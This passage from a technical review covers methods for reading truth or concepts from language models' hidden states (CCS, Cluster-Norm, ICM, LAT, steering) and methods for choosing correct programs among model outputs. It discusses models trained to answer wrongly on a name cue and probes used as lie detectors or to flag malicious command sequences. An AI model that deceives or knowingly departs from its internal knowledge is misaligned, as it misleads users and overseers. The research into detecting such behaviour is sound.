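Even without a distracting feature, centring can remove most of the variance due to truth if the answers are unbalanced. When "Yes" is right for a share $p$ of the questions, centring leaves a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of that variance, by the earlier formula, or about 4 percent when $p$ is 0.99. This problem is realistic because people looking for rare failures usually have data in which nearly everything is fine.

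Unbalanced answers also cause errors when the method finds the right direction. Suppose truth separates the two versions of each question by $D$ along this direction, and a fraction $p$ of the questions have the answer "Yes". After centring, the "Yes" questions score $2(1-p)D$ and the "No" questions score $-2pD$. With 90 percent "Yes" answers, these scores are $0.2D$ and $-1.8D$, so the larger group lies just above zero, where the method divides "Yes" from "No". If other influences spread the scores in each group normally with a standard deviation of $0.5D$, the method classifies about 34 percent of the "Yes" questions as "No", compared with 2 percent in a balanced dataset.

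AUROC avoids this second problem because it depends only on how the examples are ranked. It is the probability that a random correct example scores higher than a random incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to measure how well CCS and PCA rank solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and vary the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent.

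When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as the variance formula predicts. When all were incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. The formula can't explain this difference, because it treats $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ alike.

It assumes, however, that truth separates every pair by the same amount. Suppose the gap is 2 for correct solutions, 4 for solutions with an obvious error and 0 for solutions with a subtle one. After centring, the variance along the direction of truth is 0 if all solutions are correct, but 4 if all are incorrect and half of the errors are obvious. This pattern of gaps is only a guess, but researchers could check it by measuring them.

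The second test in the study is closer to judging programs. Each example was a sequence of ten terminal commands that was either safe or ended by downloading and running malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe fitted only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Labels from an easy, unrelated task can therefore be more useful than unbalanced data from the right task, at least in a capable enough model.

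### Removing unwanted features by clustering

The "Banana" example suggests a fix, which is to centre the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs separately. The group means are (0, 5) and (0, 1), and subtracting them leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in both groups, so the pairs now differ only in truth.

Laurito and colleagues automate this with a method called Cluster-Norm, which doesn't require knowing the distracting feature in advance. They average the two hidden states in each pair and group the pairs whose averages are similar. They use the averages because combining one true and one false version should cancel the difference between true and false while preserving the effect of the random word. Within each group, they normalize the two versions separately, as Burns and colleagues do for the whole dataset.

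The table gives accuracy in percent on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster-Norm helped considerably in three of the four comparisons but made almost no difference to PCA with Alice's opinion. It also didn't reduce the sensitivity to prompt wording, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to there being no distracting feature to remove. Canavan and colleagues later tried it on math problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, and found that it didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

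The variance formula also implies a weakness in the method. Both versions of a favorable review contain the same praise, which remains in their average, so the groups could separate favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. "Positive" would then be the right answer for every pair in one group, and centring would remove the truth direction there. The gains on film reviews suggest that this didn't happen in those experiments, but Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on these averages containing no information about the answer, and that this needs further study.

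### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

Inserted opinions test whether a probe can ignore a distraction in the prompt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the harder case in which the model's own output is wrong. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so 22 + 59 = 91 counted as true. Training eight language models on each of 12 datasets gave 96 modified models.

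In the main test, they fitted probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. They then measured the share of the gap between a weak and a strong reference probe that each method recovered. On average, the weak probe, fitted to Bob's answers, had an AUROC of 0.53, and the strong one, fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts, had 0.87:

| Method | Fitted on | Share of the gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
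|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PCA on differences | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| PCA on differences | All questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The unlabeled methods did much worse when the training set included both names. This may be because the pairs then differ in two prominent ways, in whether the answer is true and in whether it matches what the model has learned to output. In Alice's prompts the true answer is also the learned output, so a direction for either will sort the pairs correctly. The results on Bob's questions show that the methods often found a direction for truth anyway.

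Choosing the training pairs well may therefore help more than changing the loss. A researcher can leave out examples in which an unwanted feature is likely to dominate, but this requires knowing which examples to trust. Mallen and colleagues knew this because they created the errors themselves. They also used labels to choose the signs of the probes trained without labels.

### Checking a probe with opposite statements

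Another response is to keep CCS but test whether its probe treats opposite statements consistently. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) ran this test on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as a stereotype with its denial, and appended both "Yes" and "No" to each. They emphasize that they aim to evaluate the probe, not to make it more accurate.

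One of their two measures is the contradiction index. If $s_Y$ and $s_N$ are the probe's probabilities for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and $u_Y$ and $u_N$ those for the harmful one, the index is

$$s_Y u_Y + s_N u_N$$

One measure is high when the probe accepts both a safe statement and its harmful opposite, or rejects both. If the probabilities of accepting and rejecting are 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, the measure is 0.17. If they are 0.85 and 0.15 for the safe statement and 0.88 and 0.12 for the harmful one, it is 0.77. The other measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of accepting one statement with the probability of rejecting its opposite, and is close to zero when the two match.

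As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the two measures by about 0.3 on average. Replacing simple negations with a mixture of negations and rephrasings changed them by less than 0.1. The probes therefore seem to depend on the meaning of "not" and not only on an extra word being there. But these averages include only layers where the probe sorted at least 62.5 percent of statements correctly, and selecting those layers requires labels.

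A good score doesn't show which property the probe detects. If the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86 for the safe statement and 0.91 and 0.09 for the harmful one, the probe accepts the harmful statement, but the contradiction index is still 0.20, nearly as good as in the first example. The harmful statements also tend to be both false and offensive, so a probe for social acceptability could pass the test as easily as a probe for truth.

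### Labels that predict one another

Since 2025, some researchers have looked for consistency in a model's answers instead of its hidden states. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For labels $y_i$ on examples $x_i$, it maximizes

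$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem that are both labeled true. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model considers most probable and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it can escape from a poor start.

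Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on these labels. The table compares their accuracy in percent with that of CCS and of models fine-tuned on labels supplied from outside:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of GSM8K solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

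The supplied labels in the last row came from crowdworkers, and ICM outperformed them. The comparison with CCS is less direct because ICM changes the model's weights, while CCS fits only a linear probe. But CCS also had an advantage, since its figures are for the best layer and the better sign.

The new term rules out most of the features in the first theorem. If labels depend on whether a question has an odd number of letters, a model will probably be bad at predicting one label from the others. For four examples, the sum of logarithms is −2.8 if each label has a probability of 0.5, and −0.4 if each has a probability of 0.9. But the term doesn't rule out prominent features other than truth. A model could easily learn to predict labels that depend on whether a prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed".

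Wen and colleagues also tested a concept that had no reason to be prominent in the model. The task was to pick the better of two poems, and the right answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this failure. It argues that ICM, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own answers all maximize the joint likelihood of the model's behavior, exactly or approximately, and that they succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data. Although ICM's search uses no labels, what it finds depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

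### Do the newer methods still follow the most prominent feature?

In most cases they do, according to Canavan and colleagues, who tested prompting methods as well as probes. On these datasets they replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. This method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers infer from these results that the professor's opinion was probably more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, but they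 didn't measure prominence separately.

Another experiment in the same paper used political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, the results of all the methods matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as intended. Nearly all the methods still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt was about accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components instead of using only the first.

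Another test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. Ideally, the scores would be extreme for the mathematics and close to the middle for the value judgments. But with Llama 3.1 70B, all the unlabeled methods gave scores about as extreme for the judgments as for the mathematics. CCS instead separated the examples by dataset. An extreme score therefore doesn't show that a question has a correct answer.

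Canavan and colleagues tried combining the CCS loss with labels from an easier task, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features. They also combined many unlabeled probes, in case one of them tracked the right feature. Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither was reliable across their tests. All these results come from Llama 3.1 models released in 2024, so they don't show whether truth is more prominent in newer models.

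## How is a chosen concept read from pairs in a frozen model?

LAT makes the intended difference between inputs prominent, which can help if an unlabeled contrast tends to find the most prominent difference. The experimenter picks a concept such as risk, names it in the prompt and chooses texts that vary in it, whereas CCS can find any property that differs within its pairs. The concept doesn't need a negation, and it can come in degrees. The model's weights stay fixed.

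### The algorithm

For a concept, the procedure that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 has eight steps:

1. Put each text into a template, such as "Consider the amount of risk in the following", then the text, then "The amount of risk is". This needs no label for any single text, but someone has to find texts that vary in risk.
2. Run the model and record the last token's hidden state at every layer. No labels.
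3. Divide the texts into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them. No labels if the pairs are random.
4. Subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair and rescale the difference vector to length 1. No labels.
5. Apply PCA to the difference vectors at each layer and keep the first principal component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector. No labels.
6. Choose the sign that gives texts with more of the concept higher scores. This uses labels.
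7. Choose the layer that works best on validation examples. This uses labels.
8. Put a new text into the same template and take the dot product of its hidden state with the reading vector. No labels.

To answer a multiple-choice question, the experimenter scores each answer this way and picks the highest.

The accuracy of the direction depends heavily on the template. It fell sharply when Zou and colleagues gave the model descriptions of more and less pleasant situations without asking about happiness. Asking about the concept probably makes the model compute it at the last token, where the model would otherwise represent whatever helps to continue the story.

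Without the rescaling in step 4, a few pairs with large difference vectors could determine the result. Suppose four difference vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a fifth pair, with one unusually long text, gives (0, 10). The variance is 0.8 along the first axis and 16 along the second, so PCA returns the direction of the fifth pair. After rescaling, the fifth vector is (0, 1) and the variance along the second axis falls to 0.16. This is below the 0.8 along the first axis, so PCA returns the first axis.

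For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues alternate the order of subtraction so that centring doesn't remove the difference. The version of PCA in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives each difference a random sign instead. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, keep the rescaling but replace PCA with a sum of the rescaled differences. They always subtract the example without the concept from the one with it. If the rescaled differences scatter evenly around a common direction, their sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction. Like a difference of means, this method requires knowing which example in each pair has the concept, and it gives the direction's sign.

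Step 1 uses more information than the word "unsupervised" suggests. An experimenter who collects scenarios that differ mainly in risk already has a good idea of which ones are risky. For the concept of power, Zou and colleagues went further and used human rankings to form pairs with large gaps in power, because the resulting directions worked better on new examples.

### What the directions could read in 2023

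Zou and colleagues tested LAT most thoroughly on truthfulness, with three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat and TruthfulQA. Their standard baseline picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. A second baseline asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". They fitted LAT on three sets of examples: 50 school science questions, five question-answer pairs that a model had written, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

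| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's rating | LAT, science questions | LAT, generated examples | LAT, sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often have an internal concept of the truth and knowingly depart from it when they answer. The smallest model's results best support the claim of an internal concept, because its ratings were almost as poor as its answers while LAT did far better. For the 70-billion model, asking for a rating recovers 29 of the 40 points that LAT gains over the standard baseline. Much of the gap therefore comes from how the standard test extracts an answer, which is weak evidence of dishonesty. For the 13-billion model, LAT's advantage over the rating is at most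 4 points, and it disappears with the science questions. The choice of layer also matters here, since the best layer in hindsight reached 64.2 percent with the sample questions instead of 54.2.

They also compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples in the prompt, and gave both methods the same number of examples. Averaged over the three sizes of LLaMA-2, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, was 48.4 percent with prompting and 59.2 percent with LAT. On the reading test RACE, it was 49.5 percent with prompting and 60.3 percent with LAT. On CommonsenseQA, LAT's average was less than a point higher, and the largest model did worse with LAT than with prompting. A few LAT runs were much less accurate than average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to small samples that happen to differ in some superficial feature, which then becomes the first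 principal component. Naming the concept in the prompt makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

On six datasets, LAT averaged 82 percent with a version of DeBERTa, compared with 69 percent for CCS. The CCS figures come from Burns and colleagues' paper, which used different prompts. LAT used a template for each dataset and read the hidden state of the word that names the concept, such as "plausible". PCA on Burns and colleagues' pairs did slightly worse than CCS with this model, so LAT's templates and choice of token probably explain most of its lead.

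The same choice of token affects how much an opinion in the prompt lowers the method's accuracy. When the prompt suggested a random answer, LAT's accuracy on TruthfulQA with the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.9 to 37.9 percent at the last token, but only from 52.0 to 49.2 percent at the "truth" in "truthfulness", a few tokens earlier. The earlier token's advantage was much smaller with the 70-billion-parameter model, and on the science questions, accuracy fell at least as much at some tokens of "truthfulness" as at the last token.

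LAT also worked for concepts other than truth and falsehood. With 50 training pairs and 25 validation pairs, it identified the more probable of two events 92.6 percent of the time and the riskier of two actions 90.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was 81.0 percent for the pleasantness of situations and 72.5 percent for power. GPT-3.5 wrote the events and actions at requested levels, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" and from "very risky" to "not risky", so the wording may have made these contrasts easier to detect than natural ones.

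The honesty direction is harder to interpret. It distinguished, with over 90 percent accuracy, texts under an instruction to be honest from texts under an instruction to be dishonest, but it might only track the instruction. Zou and colleagues then used it as a lie detector on conversations without such an instruction, where it responded to lies but also to phrases in which the model only discussed lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. These are selected examples without error rates, and they fit a direction that tracks the topic of dishonesty about as well as one that tracks dishonesty itself.

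### Does moving along the direction change behavior?

A direction can predict a concept that the model never uses. Steering provides a check: if the direction matters to the model's computation, adding it to the hidden states should change the output in the expected way. A researcher can also remove it. The two operations are

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

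where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The second operation leaves a hidden state with a score of zero on $v$. If the model can still tell pleasant situations from unpleasant ones, it must have the information elsewhere too.

Zou and colleagues applied both tests to five directions for the pleasantness of a situation in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They cut 250 descriptions off in the middle, had the model continue each one once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Logistic regression, a probe trained with labels, gave the most accurate direction, but steering with it changed almost nothing. Subtracting the hidden state for "Hate" from that for "Love" gave a direction that classified and steered well, but removing it had no noticeable effect. The PCA direction had a clear effect in all the tests, and the difference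 of means did best overall. The sentiment check is weak, though, because a direction that only made the wording more cheerful would also pass.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) offers an explanation for the probe's failure, using a distinction from neuroimaging. A probe finds a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. A difference of means finds a pattern, the direction in which the hidden states move when the concept changes. Suppose a concept has the value $z = \pm 1$, an unrelated factor $n$ varies widely, and the hidden state is $(z+n,\, n)$. The best probe is $(1, -1)$, because it subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers $z$ exactly. Changing the concept moves only the first entry, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. Steering along the filter also changes the second entry, which produces hidden states that changing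 the concept alone would never produce. In an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter toward the pattern.

A failure to steer therefore doesn't show that a direction tracks the wrong concept. Successful steering is more informative, but adding LAT's fixed reading vector improved truthfulness only modestly, raising standard accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.0 to 34.1 percent for the 7-billion model and from 35.9 to 42.4 percent for the 13-billion one. Zou and colleagues got much larger gains, to 47.9 and 54.0 percent, by computing a new vector for every input. They ran the model with the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and added the difference between the two hidden states, which took more than three times the usual computation. This shows that contrasting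 instructions can change the model's answers even though asking for truthful ones did not help. It is weaker evidence about whether a single direction represents truth in every input.

### How LAT compares with labeled methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared LAT with its alternatives on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or programming errors, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense to make the test harder.

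The comparison includes sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and another model describes the feature in words. The table gives average AUROC for detecting a concept and a steering score from 0 to 2. The steering score is high only if the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

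| Method | Labels | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature with the best training AUROC | To choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| LAT | No | 0.712 | 0.127 |
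| Autoencoder feature chosen by description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on single hidden states | Positive examples only | 0.652 | 0.105 |

LAT did better than chance but far worse than the difference of means, and worse than simply counting words. When about 1 percent of texts contained the concept, LAT's F1 score at its best threshold was between 0.07 and 0.34, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for the difference of means. On the balanced test set, LAT's F1 was 0.70 to 0.83, but labeling every text positive would score 0.67.

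Wu and colleagues tested a reduced version of LAT. They formed random pairs from the hidden states of all tokens in the training texts, without a template that asks about the concept. The texts include prose, code and mathematics, so their largest differences are unlikely to involve a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. LAT performed about the same when it used only texts with the concept, which suggests that it gained little from contrasting them with texts without it. The description of the method also includes no step for choosing the sign of the principal component before scoring. The wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so if a quarter of such directions had the wrong sign, the average would be 0.70.

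The labeled methods also had an advantage, because GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contain a concept and the Gemma models wrote most of the others, so a classifier could partly rely on authorship. Authorship helps less on the difficult test texts, which GPT-4o mini also wrote. Word counts did well too, which suggests that many of the concepts depend on vocabulary, unlike truth or program correctness. AxBench therefore gives good reason to use labels when they are available, but it doesn't test how well LAT reads truthfulness with its full template. Ribeiro and colleagues, who compare both constructions on programs, also note earlier reports that a difference of means often beats PCA.

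The steering column agrees with Zou and colleagues' result for logistic regression. The linear probe came second in detection but steered worse than LAT. Choosing autoencoder features by their AUROC raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score. Steering is a useful additional test of a direction, but it can't replace testing how well the direction detects the concept in new examples.

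A single direction may also be too simple for concepts with many values. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on six such concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. Affine subspaces, which combine a fixed offset with several directions, steered more reliably than single directions and covered more of each concept's values. Much of the advantage came from the offset, which was the average hidden state of examples of the concept. Difference vectors can't provide this offset, because it cancels in the subtraction. None of the ten methods consistently beat prompting, and LAT was not among those tested.

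### Contrasting images for a single neuron

Unlike LAT, which searches for a direction that matches a chosen concept, neuron labeling starts with a single neuron and searches for words that describe what activates it. The usual evidence is a set of images that strongly activate the neuron, but if they all show spiders in webs, it's unclear whether the neuron responds to the spider or the web.

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) match each image that activates a neuron with the most similar image that activates it less than average. The network's activity determines the order of each pair, so nobody has to label the images. Given both sets, a model that describes images produced longer and more varied labels, with the average number of different labels among 600 for 200 neurons rising from 390 to 529. For most of the describing models, the labels also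 correlated better with the neurons' activity, by over 18 percent in the best case.

The contrasting images also help to choose among the proposed labels. Let $\phi^{+}$ and $\phi^{-}$ be vectors of length 1 that represent the activating image and its match. The method computes

$$\phi^{+} - \gamma\,(\phi^{+} \cdot \phi^{-})\,\phi^{-}$$

and looks for the label closest to the weighted sum of the results. If $\phi^{+}$ is (0.6, 0.8), with the first entry for the web and the second for the insects and leaves around it, and $\phi^{-}$ is (0, 1), then $\gamma = 1$ leaves only the web, (0.6, 0). For one neuron this changed the label from "spider" to "spider web". To measure faithfulness, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and recorded how strongly they activated the neuron, as a share of its maximum. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the average rose from 28.2 to 34.4 percent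 compared with the same procedure without contrasting images.

A close match between the activating and contrasting images can also remove part of what the neuron detects. For a neuron that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals, and the subtraction suppressed so many shared animal features that the method chose the label "elephant tree", a plant. On images of skin lesions, the activating and contrasting sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 long. The labels selected this way from the eight standard diagnoses correlated less well with the neurons' activity than labels selected without contrast. Halving the subtraction and adding labels proposed from the contrasting images gave the best result in that experiment.

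## Can unlabeled programs be told apart by comparing outputs and probabilities?

LAT's pairs originally came from ordinary text, but Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues adapted the method to code. They justified their unlabeled pairs by citing three papers on choosing among several programs written for the same task. If a model solves a task in 30 percent of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct program about 97 percent of the time, but the user still has to find it. The method in one of the papers compares the programs' outputs, and the methods in the other two compare probabilities that a language model assigns.

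### Finding an input on which programs disagree

A common way to select a program is to have a model write tests and keep the programs that pass, but many tests don't separate the candidates. For the task of adding up the odd numbers at even positions, the list 1, 1 is useless as a test because the correct program and the one that starts at position 1 both return 1. The earlier list 3, 4, 5, 7 separates them, since the correct program returns 8 and the other returns 7.

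In *Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models*, Fan, Ruan and colleagues (2024) present LLMCodeChoice, a tool that samples several programs, finds an input on which their outputs differ, and asks a language model which output fits the task description. In their example, the model must decide whether the result for 3, 4, 5, 7 should be 7 or 8. Fan and colleagues found that models judge outputs more reliably when choosing from several options.

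According to *ExPairT-LLM* (2025), a paper on a related selection method, the tool finds the inputs by fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs the programs on many automatically generated inputs. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send a program down each possible path.

The result can differ from a majority vote. If six of ten programs return 7 and four return 8, a vote selects 7, but the language model can choose 8. Fan and colleagues also object that a vote gives developers no reason to trust the choice, whereas anyone can check by hand whether 8 is right for this list.

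On HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, LLMCodeChoice improved pass@1, the share of tasks solved by a single program, by 3.6 to 7 percent over CodeT, which selects programs by how well they agree with model-written tests. The gain depends on the language model's judgment, and errors can accumulate. If a choice takes three questions and the model answers each correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets all three right about 73 percent of the time.

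The selected outputs also exposed ambiguous task descriptions. In the example, 7 is correct if positions are counted from one, so the "wrong" program may follow a different reading of the task. Fan and colleagues even found incorrect reference solutions in the benchmarks, which matters for Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues because their pairs depend on HumanEval's reference solutions being correct.

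### Scoring the task given the program

A language model can also rank programs without running them. It assigns each token a probability given the task and the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole program. But ranking by this product favors short programs. A program of five tokens with a probability of 0.7 each gets 0.17, while one of forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets 0.015. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this advantage but favors repetitive programs, whose tokens are easy to predict.

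Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, add a second probability, that of the original task description given the program. They show the model the program, ask for a description, and compute how probable the original description is as the answer, without having the model write one. For example, if the task is to return the decimal part of a number, a program that does this makes the words "return the decimal part" fairly probable, while an empty program doesn't.

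They call the model a coder when it scores the program and a reviewer when it scores the task, and rank programs by the product of the two probabilities. These invented numbers for the odd-number task show how the product can reverse a ranking:

| Program | Probability given the task | Probability of the task given the program | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
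| Adds up the odd numbers at even positions | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

The useless program is four times as probable given the task, but the correct one has a product 2.5 times as large. Bayes' rule explains the reversal. For a task $x$ and a program $y$,

$$p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)^2}{p(y)}$$

Since $p(x)$ is the same for every candidate, the product penalizes programs that are probable regardless of the task. The numbers in the table imply that, without a task, the useless program is 40 times as probable as the correct one.

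This equation holds exactly only if both probabilities come from one consistent distribution, and using two different prompts doesn't guarantee that. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing $p(y)$ directly, which in theory gives the same ranking, but it generally worked worse.

To find each score's biases, they added three useless programs to the candidates for every task in a version of MBPP. One contained only a return statement, another printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines, and the third contained only a comment repeating the task. The coder's probability favored the nearly empty program, its length-normalized version favored the repetitive one, and the reviewer tended to favor the copied task. The product of the coder's and reviewer's scores reduced these biases, because a program needs a reasonable score from both to rank high.

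The main experiments covered eight models and six datasets, including database queries and shell commands. The best version of the product beat the best version of the coder's score in 43 of 48 combinations, by up to 17 percentage points. The table gives accuracy in percent on HumanEval when choosing among 25 programs:

| Selection by | Codex | InCoder 6B | CodeGen 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.2 | 16.0 | 32.2 |
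| Coder | 45.1 | 20.1 | 33.5 |
| Reviewer | 61.2 | 17.6 | 37.3 |
| Product | 56.7 | 23.5 | 40.0 |
| Coder, length-normalized | 60.2 | 19.2 | 38.5 |
| Product, length-normalized | 62.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |

With Codex, an OpenAI model, choosing programs by the coder's probability was less accurate than choosing at random. Multiplying that probability by the reviewer's raised accuracy by 11.6 points. But length normalization alone raised it by 15.1 points, and adding the reviewer then raised it by only 2.3 more. Much of the reviewer's apparent benefit with Codex therefore comes from correcting the bias toward short programs.

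These figures also depend partly on running the code. Before ranking, Zhang and colleagues removed programs that crashed on a test input and programs that were obviously useless. Without the second filter, the coder's accuracy with Codex dropped to 38.1 percent.

### Considering what else the user could have asked for

The last cited method relies on how people interpret each other. Suppose one of two friends wears glasses and the other wears glasses and a hat. If someone mentions "the friend with glasses", listeners usually think of the one without a hat, because the speaker would otherwise have mentioned the hat. The Rational Speech Act framework describes this inference mathematically.

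Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to programs in *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation*. In their method, CodeRSA, the user is the speaker, and the model has to infer which program the user's instruction refers to. In the original version, a language model generates ten candidate programs and writes an instruction for each, which makes eleven instructions including the user's own, $i_0$.

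The model then computes the probability of every program $c$ under every instruction $i$, which takes 110 evaluations. Cao and colleagues call this the literal listener, because it takes each instruction at face value. A pragmatic speaker divides each probability by the same program's total over all the instructions:

$$S(i \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid i)}{\sum_{i'} P(c \mid i')}$$

The score $S(i \mid c)$ estimates how likely a user who wanted program $c$ would be to give instruction $i$. A pragmatic listener then selects the program with the highest $S(i_0 \mid c)$. The division is done separately for each program, before the candidates are compared.

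An invented example with two programs shows the effect:

| Instruction | Program A: adds up all odd numbers | Program B: adds up odd numbers at even positions |
|---|---|---|
| User's: "odd numbers at even positions" | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Written from A: "all odd numbers" | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Written from B: "odd numbers at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on" | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.075 |
| Share of the user's instruction | 0.11 | 0.40 |

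Program A is more probable under the user's instruction, but someone who wanted A would probably have asked for all odd numbers. B therefore has the larger share.

Because the probabilities of whole programs differ enormously, Cao and colleagues replace them with their logarithms and put a minus sign in front of the ratio. In the example, A scores −0.39 and B scores −0.29, so B still wins. But the logarithms make the score depend on program length. A short program with log-probabilities of −4 under the user's instruction and −6 and −8 under the alternatives scores −0.22. A longer one with −40, −42 and −44 scores −0.32, even though the ratios between its probabilities are the same.

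In the original experiment, Llama-3-8B chose among ten programs for each of 50 HumanEval tasks, and the researchers repeated this on ten random subsets. CodeRSA had the highest average accuracy, followed by the product that Zhang and colleagues proposed and then the coder's probability.

A revised version of the paper identifies a problem with dividing by the total. Several candidates may produce instructions that differ only in wording, and each instruction increases the total. If nine of ten candidates are copies of B and their instructions all have the probabilities in the table's third row, the share falls to 0.076 for B and 0.077 for A, so the method selects A, the only wrong program.

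The revision instead compares the user's instruction with one alternative at a time and counts how often a program wins. A paraphrase can then no longer inflate a total. It combines this count with a measure of how well the program fits the instructions overall. The table gives accuracy in percent on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests:

| Model | Random choice | Coder | Product | CodeRSA | At least one of ten correct |
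|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 34.3 | 40.2 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 67.2 |
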